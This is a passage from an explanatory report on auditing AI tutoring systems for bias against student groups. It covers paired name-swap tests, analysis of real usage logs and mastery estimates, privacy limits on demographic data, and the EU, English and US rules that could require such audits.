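Testing combined identities increases the number of tests further. The attributes that Gupta and colleagues used could form 5,184 Indian student profiles and 4,860 American ones, and they sampled 100 of each. An auditor has to choose a few combinations in advance, preferably ones common in the schools that will use the tutor. To detect that the gap for one combination is 10 points larger than the gap for a single trait, the auditor would need about 392 situations. That is twice the 196 needed for one gap,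 because both gaps are uncertain.

Finally, the plan should include when the company will repeat the audit, because a new foundation model or new instructions can suddenly change every reply. The auditor should keep the test situations private and replace some of them each time, so that a developer can't train the tutor to pass. A result applies only to the conditions of the test. Zhao and colleagues state that passing their benchmark does not certify that a tutor treats real students fairly.

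### Auditing real use

Test accounts show how a tutor responds to the situations an auditor thought of. Logs of real use can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but are harder to interpret because real students differ in more than their names.

Auditors can compare students from two groups who have the same mastery estimate for a skill and have made the same kind of mistake. If one group gets more hints, the tutor may be treating students differently because of who they are. The comparison should use the tutor's first reply after the mistake, since later replies depend on what the student asks for. It also needs more data than a paired test. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 392 students in each group, and a thousand messages from ten students could not replace them.

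Most LLM tutors don't store a mastery estimate, so the auditor may have to calculate one. It is safest to base the estimate on answers that ordinary code can mark, such as the solution to an equation, because any bias in a language model's marking will carry over into the estimate.

This comparison fails if the mastery estimate is biased. Suppose a tutor misreads the way students in group B explain their work, and underestimates each student's mastery by 0.2. A group B student whose estimate should be 0.8 gets 0.6, and so gets the same easy exercises as a group A student whose estimate of 0.6 is correct. An auditor who compares students at 0.6 will find that both groups get the same help, and will miss the bias because the comparison relies on the tutor's biased estimates to decide which students are alike.

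A later test that the tutor neither writes nor marks can show whether it underestimates one group's skill. Among students with an estimate of 0.6, those from group A might get 60% of the questions right and those from group B 80%. The tutor would then be underestimating group B. If the two groups scored the same at every estimated skill level, the comparison of hints would be much more trustworthy.

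Bias in the estimate can also make a fair tutor look unfair. In the MATHia records, the Bayesian model slightly overrated students who had trouble reading English. Those students would probably know a little less than others with the same estimate, so giving them somewhat more help could be reasonable.

Differences in error rates are harder to interpret than differences in test scores. On Eedi, Dang and colleagues counted a model as predicting a right answer if it put the probability of one at 0.5 or more, then compared error rates for students on free school meals with those for other students. The larger gap was about 9 points for all four models. But a gap like this can appear even when every estimate is accurate, because one group gets fewer questions right. An auditor should therefore check whether students with the same estimate do equally well.

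The later test has weaknesses too. If it relies on long word problems, it may underrate the same students the tutor underrates. If it is given months afterwards, it will also reflect what the tutor taught in the meantime, and students whom the tutor underestimated may by then really know less.

A company can reduce this problem by building the test into the tutor. For example, the tutor could set the difficulty of one question in twenty at random, regardless of its estimate of the student, and ordinary code could mark the answer. These questions would show what students can do before a wrong estimate has had much time to affect their learning.

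### Missing labels and private conversations

A tutoring company often doesn't know its students' race or family income. Schools may have this information, but often not for every student, as in the Eedi records. An auditor should report results for students with missing data as a separate group, because leaving them out means assuming that they resemble the rest.

Some auditors guess a student's group from a name or postcode. Even random errors in these guesses make any gap between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and one in five students from each is assigned to the other, a true gap of 10 points would look like 6. Real errors are not random, either. A guess based on names would count a Hispanic student called Emily Smith as White, and she may get different treatment from a Hispanic student called Juan García. A company that uses such guesses should store them where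 the tutor can't access them.

Replaying real messages requires no labels. The auditor takes a message from the logs, removes personal details, and sends it to a copy of the tutor under several names. This repeats the paired test with real students' problems and mistakes.

OpenAI used this approach in its 2024 study of ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. The researchers generated replies to real requests under different user names and used a language model to compare them, so that people did not have to read private chats. They found no overall difference in quality between groups, and fewer than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The model's ratings matched human ratings more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial ones.

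The method suits tutoring logs well, but the measure would need to change. In the worked example, no single pair of replies would look like stereotyping, despite the 12-point gap. "Check your second line" and "subtract 5 from both sides" are both polite and correct, so the problem appears only when somebody counts how often each group gets each kind of reply. An auditor should therefore have the model score specific teaching behaviours and report totals for each group. The auditor should also sort the messages by student skill, since an average over all students could hide a gap among the strong ones.

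Audits that need students' real identities raise harder privacy questions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, allows companies to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to look for bias under strict conditions. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also use safeguards such as pseudonyms, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. According to National Law Review, European data-protection bodies had recommended in January that such use remain limited to what is strictly necessary.

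These conditions are a reason to start with invented students, who have no privacy to protect. They may also make it difficult to give ethnicity data to an outside auditor. The auditor could instead write the analysis code for the company to run, so that only group totals leave the company's computers. The totals should leave out very small groups, since a figure for "the two Native American girls in Year 8" would identify them. Gender and family income are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so only the ordinary data-protection rules apply to them.

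In the United States, the student-privacy law FERPA lets schools share records under a written agreement for studies that aim to improve instruction. That could cover an audit that links tutor logs to a district's labels and test scores.

### Who can demand an audit

No law or official standard described here clearly requires both results. Schools can still ask for them, and several existing or planned rules would support the request.

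The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an identity test. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate learning outcomes in education, including when those outcomes steer what a student learns next. A tutor that estimates mastery and picks exercises seems to qualify. A chatbot that only answers questions may not, although its replies leave more room for stereotyping.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the date these rules start to apply to uses such as education. The July amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

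Even then, the duty may not lead to an audit like the one in the example. The relevant article concerns the data a company uses to train and test its system, so a company might comply without comparing how the tutor replies to two students. For systems that are not high-risk, the amendment permits the use of sensitive data to look for bias but explicitly creates no duty to look.

According to the Department for Education's guidance *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, developers of AI products for schools in England should test them with a "diverse and realistic range" of users, and test new versions for safety before release. The guidance links this testing to the Equality Act 2010, which bans discrimination, and to schools' duty to consider equality in their decisions. However, its section on testing sets no limit for bias and doesn't explain what counts as sufficient testing.

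Under other parts of the guidance, products should record students' prompts and the replies, which creates the logs needed to audit real use. They should also start with hints and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. An auditor could check whether a tutor follows this rule equally for all groups.

The English rules may soon become stronger. In November 2026 the government began consulting on a certification scheme for education technology, which would focus on whether products meet safety requirements. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). The government would run the scheme itself and could legally require companies to take part if too few join (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). How useful the scheme is for detecting stereotyping will depend on whether certifiers test the products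 or only read the companies' documents. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, argued in evidence to the UK Parliament for independent audits of how systems behave.

American federal law bans discrimination by race, national origin, sex and disability in schools that receive federal money, but it does not require them to test a tutor before using it. Parents can complain to the Department of Education's civil-rights office, but suing is harder. A 2001 Supreme Court decision lets private individuals sue over racial discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act only if it was intentional, not because a neutral practice had unequal effects. The Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules against unequal effects in December 2025.

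The paired test is more useful as legal evidence than a comparison of average outcomes because it shows that the tutor responds to the name itself. It is less clear whether a court would see that as intentional discrimination by a school that didn't know about it.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law covering AI used in important decisions about educational opportunity, but in 2025 it postponed the law's start to June 2026. A district there should check what is now in force before relying on it. Even if the law is in force, a tutor's everyday hints may not count as important decisions.

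The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) points out that AI tools affect American students without any consistent civil-rights review. It argues that states and the Department of Education could already use their purchasing and oversight powers to change this. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, goes further and argues that AI tools that teach children should have to pass a bias test before they are eligible for district contracts. If that test changed only students' identities, a tutor that gives every student the same hint, regardless of skill, would pass.

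A district can avoid this through its contract, which could require the company to report the skill effect and the identity effect, with confidence intervals, before each major update. The district could also reserve the right to open its own test accounts, and ask for a yearly comparison of mastery estimates with the district's test scores.

The contract should name the groups to compare, including low-income students. Neither the Equality Act nor American federal civil-rights law protects students on the basis of family income, yet income had a significant effect in every model that Gupta and colleagues tested.
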